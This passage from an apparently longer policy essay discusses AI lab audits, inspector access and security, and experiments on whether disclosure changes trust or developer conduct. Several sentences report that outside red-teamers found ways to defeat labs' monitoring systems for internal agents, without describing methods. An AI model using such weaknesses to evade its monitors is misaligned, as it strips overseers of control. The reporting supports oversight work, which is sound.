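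- Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by registered evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the government. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. Pending bills lapse when a new Congress takes office in January 2027, so the Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may act faster than Congress. They also report that some incoming committee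 leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' control over the subject.

### Trade secrets, security and box-ticking

Companies object that inspectors will see, and perhaps publish, information that is valuable to competitors. Keeping inspectors' access confidential resolves much of this concern. The harder cases involve facts that are both commercially valuable and relevant to safety, and a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that these had caused disputes. For example, Anthropic's decision to keep its architecture off limits probably won't stop METR from checking whether the company ran a test, but it could matter more if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR's right to object publicly to a redaction is a reasonable compromise, although readers will learn only that the two sides disagree, without seeing the redacted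 information.

Security is a more serious concern, because every inspector is another possible target for thieves. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on a lab's own hardware and premises, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, should reduce this risk. The risk is also worth accepting because the labs' own security can fail. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several ways to defeat it.

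Other critics fear that audits will produce little more than reassuring documents. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR had similar trouble at OpenAI in the summer, when its researchers had more material than they could read.

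A small team can find real problems if it chooses where to look. Earlier in 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The employee found them because the task was to break the systems. A company can't pass that kind of test by writing a better policy, and an auditor who only confirmed that a monitoring system existed would have missed all of the vulnerabilities.

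Auditors can also grow too close to the companies they audit, as has happened in finance. The FRONTIER Act would require the government's own auditors to report every year on whether the AI audit industry was still independent. The White House accord has no such requirement, and the companies that sign it choose their own auditors.

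## Experiments: does disclosure change trust or conduct?

Indices, audits and disclosure laws are based on the assumption that transparency does some good. Bommasani and colleagues argue, for example, that more transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust". Researchers could test this by giving people different information about the same company, or by making some companies disclose more than others. Very few have tried, and no published experiment seems to have varied what people learn about a real lab's system cards, audits or secrets. Nobody has randomly assigned labs to disclose more.

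Existing experiments test trust in imaginary companies, people's ability to use information about AI products, and behavior in games that imitate an AI race.

### Trust in imaginary AI companies

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) ran the closest experiment on trust, reported in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*. In February 2024 they asked 600 people in Singapore to grade short descriptions of AI companies. Each description covered five features, each with three possible levels. Participants graded 40 descriptions, the first 13 for practice.

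| What the description said about the company | Change in grade, compared with the lowest level |
|---|---|
| Gives full explanations of how its AI works | +1.82 |
| Gives selective explanations | +0.87 |
| Sees how its AI benefits society and uses customers' feedback | +1.52 |
| Sees the benefits but ignores feedback | +0.69 |
| Follows international standards, not just its own | +0.62 |
| Follows national standards | +0.47 |
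| Makes AI that copes with many complex situations | +0.14 |

A company with the lowest level of every feature got a grade of about 2.9, so an extra 1.8 for full explanations is a large effect. When participants chose between two companies that each had one strength, they preferred the one with full explanations 72% of the time.

This is good evidence that people like openness, but it doesn't show that openness earns deserved trust. Participants read a sentence saying that the company explained how its technology works, but they never saw the explanation, and a careless company could truthfully make the same claim. The sentence also didn't cover failed safety tests or break-ins. Fully disclosing those might well reduce trust in a company, perhaps justifiably.

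Following international standards raised the grade only about a third as much as full explanations did. This Singapore result doesn't show how people would respond to an audit, because a company can follow a standard without anyone checking. It therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with polling, cited by Brundage and colleagues, in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to companies' own assessments, and even to direct testing by the government.

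An earlier experiment, *In AI We Trust?* (2019), covered decisions that people or AI systems might make, such as choosing a meal or recommending what should happen to a criminal defendant. Participants considered a process much more trustworthy when they had information about how its developers had trained and tested the model. This information is closer to what a system card contains, but participants rated the decision process, not the company behind it.

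### Disclosing the use of AI

A better-known set of experiments seems to show the opposite. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclose using AI in their work are trusted less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The people who disclosed included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

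These results concern people who use AI, not the companies that develop it, so they are not evidence that labs lose trust by being open. A professor who admits using AI to grade essays reveals that she did less of the work herself than her students may have assumed. OpenAI makes no such admission when it publishes a safety test, because everyone already knows that it makes AI.

Trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person admitted it, and the same might be true of companies. If so, Google would have done better to announce its Gemini incident before journalists reported it. But nobody has tested this with an AI lab, and a company may reasonably hope that an incident it keeps quiet will never be discovered.

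*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that readers trusted news articles less when a detailed note explained how journalists had used AI, but not when the note was less detailed. A long system card could conceivably reduce trust too, although people who read system cards are probably looking for detail.

### Whether people can use the information

Disclosure should ideally move trust from bad products to good ones, rather than raise trust in all of them. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or let one of ten simulated AI systems answer for them. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time.

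Some participants knew only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. Showing the score helped most when bad systems were rare.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system was good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

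People who saw the score used AI no more often, but they did better because they chose better systems. Their trust therefore became more accurate without increasing overall. But a score loses most of its value if bad products are common and many of them score well. The capability results that AI companies publish may have the same weakness, since a careless developer can also build a model that tests well.

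In the market with nine bad systems, another group saw a second score that identified the one good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people who saw no scores. Yet they handed over only 58% of their decisions and made the rest themselves, even though the good system was right far more often than most people are at these tasks.

The experiment can't show whether disclosure improves developers' conduct, because the quality of each system was fixed. The participants also bore the consequences of their own bad choices, unlike the victims of an AI agent's break-in.

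### Racing games

Experiments on conduct are even rarer. The main one with human players is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Its researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary company that competed against one other company.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won a large prize but risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had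 chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was close to zero.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices. Among players in an even race who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, the figure was only about 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance.

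The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to be safer mainly when both players had been safe in the previous round, and that pattern was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. When players had themselves just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead tended to play slightly less safely, if anything. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether players were more or less careful in the 10% group.

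Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. It doesn't test secrecy either, because players always saw their rival's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. Hiding that information from half the pairs would be a simple test of whether openness between competitors leads to caution. If people do copy what they see, openness could make them more or less careful, depending on how their rivals behave.

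Players also risked only their own earnings, while a lab's mistakes can harm the public. The Future of Life Institute funded part of the research, which is a reason to look closely at the title's claim, but the researchers did report their failed predictions.

Language models aren't a good substitute for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but people responded mainly to their rival's last move, while nothing the researchers measured predicted that model's choices well.

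Models may not understand the game they are playing. Pham and colleagues separately tested a smaller model, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of play. So researchers can't learn how a lab's leaders would behave by asking a chatbot to play their role.

### Disclosure in other industries

New disclosure laws sometimes create natural experiments, because researchers can compare the companies a law covers with similar ones it doesn't. But there are so few frontier developers that comparing those above and below SB 53's revenue threshold would reveal very little, so the closest tests of whether disclosure changes conduct come from other industries.

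The best-known example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles, where restaurants display a letter grade from an official inspection. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell after the grades were introduced. If they were right, disclosure led restaurants to improve something customers can't see for themselves. Supporters of AI transparency hope it will have the same effect on AI developers.

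Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader disputed that finding in a 2019 re-analysis. Illness can fall after a new rule for other reasons, such as the end of an outbreak, and places without the rule are a fair comparison only if illness would have followed the same course in both places had the rule not been introduced. The best-known example of disclosure working is therefore doubtful evidence that grades reduce hospital admissions.

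Erlei and colleagues' review of earlier research is more positive, concluding that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and attracted customers to the better ones. Both could be true without a measurable fall in illness if what inspectors score is only loosely related to what makes people sick. AI safety grades could likewise be based on things only loosely related to actual safety.

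In health care, public report cards changed what patients and providers did, but they also encouraged providers to select patients by risk. A surgeon can improve a published survival rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. An AI company could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

Makers of healthier foods tend to volunteer nutrition information, while makers of less healthy foods often don't. Compulsory labels reveal the unfavorable information too, and Erlei and colleagues report that these labels change what people buy. This supports making AI disclosure compulsory, although few people can interpret a test for dangerous capabilities as they can a calorie count.

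Disclosure can also make conduct worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in 2005 that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice. Advisers may feel less obliged to be fair to someone they have warned, or may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect. Anthropic's promise to explain itself publicly if it goes ahead without adequate safeguards could help outsiders object, but it could also make executives feel they had done their duty. There is no evidence that this has happened, and advising one person is very different from running an AI company.

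### When disclosure is likely to work

Disclosure is most likely to improve conduct when people can compare the facts, someone can act on them, and a bad result harms the company. AI disclosure only partly meets these conditions.

Restaurant letter grades are easier to compare than system cards. Two system cards may report different tests, or the same test under different conditions, and each developer chooses much of what to include. The outside indices are easier to compare, but neither measures only conduct. Restaurants also don't grade themselves. Brundage and colleagues describe AI companies' compliance with their voluntary commitments as "uneven", which makes outside checks more important.

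Diners who see a restaurant's bad grade can eat somewhere else, and businesses and ordinary users can similarly switch AI products. But switching does little for people attacked by an AI agent they have never used. Because regulators can act for those people, confidential reports to a regulator might change a lab's conduct more than a public document would, provided the regulator has the staff to understand the reports and the power to respond. No experiment has compared confidential reporting with public disclosure.

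AI disclosure is furthest from meeting the condition about cost, because a lab can end up worse off for reporting a failure than for never looking for one, as OpenAI found when California sued. Restaurants can't avoid a bad grade by not checking their own kitchens, because an inspector checks them anyway.
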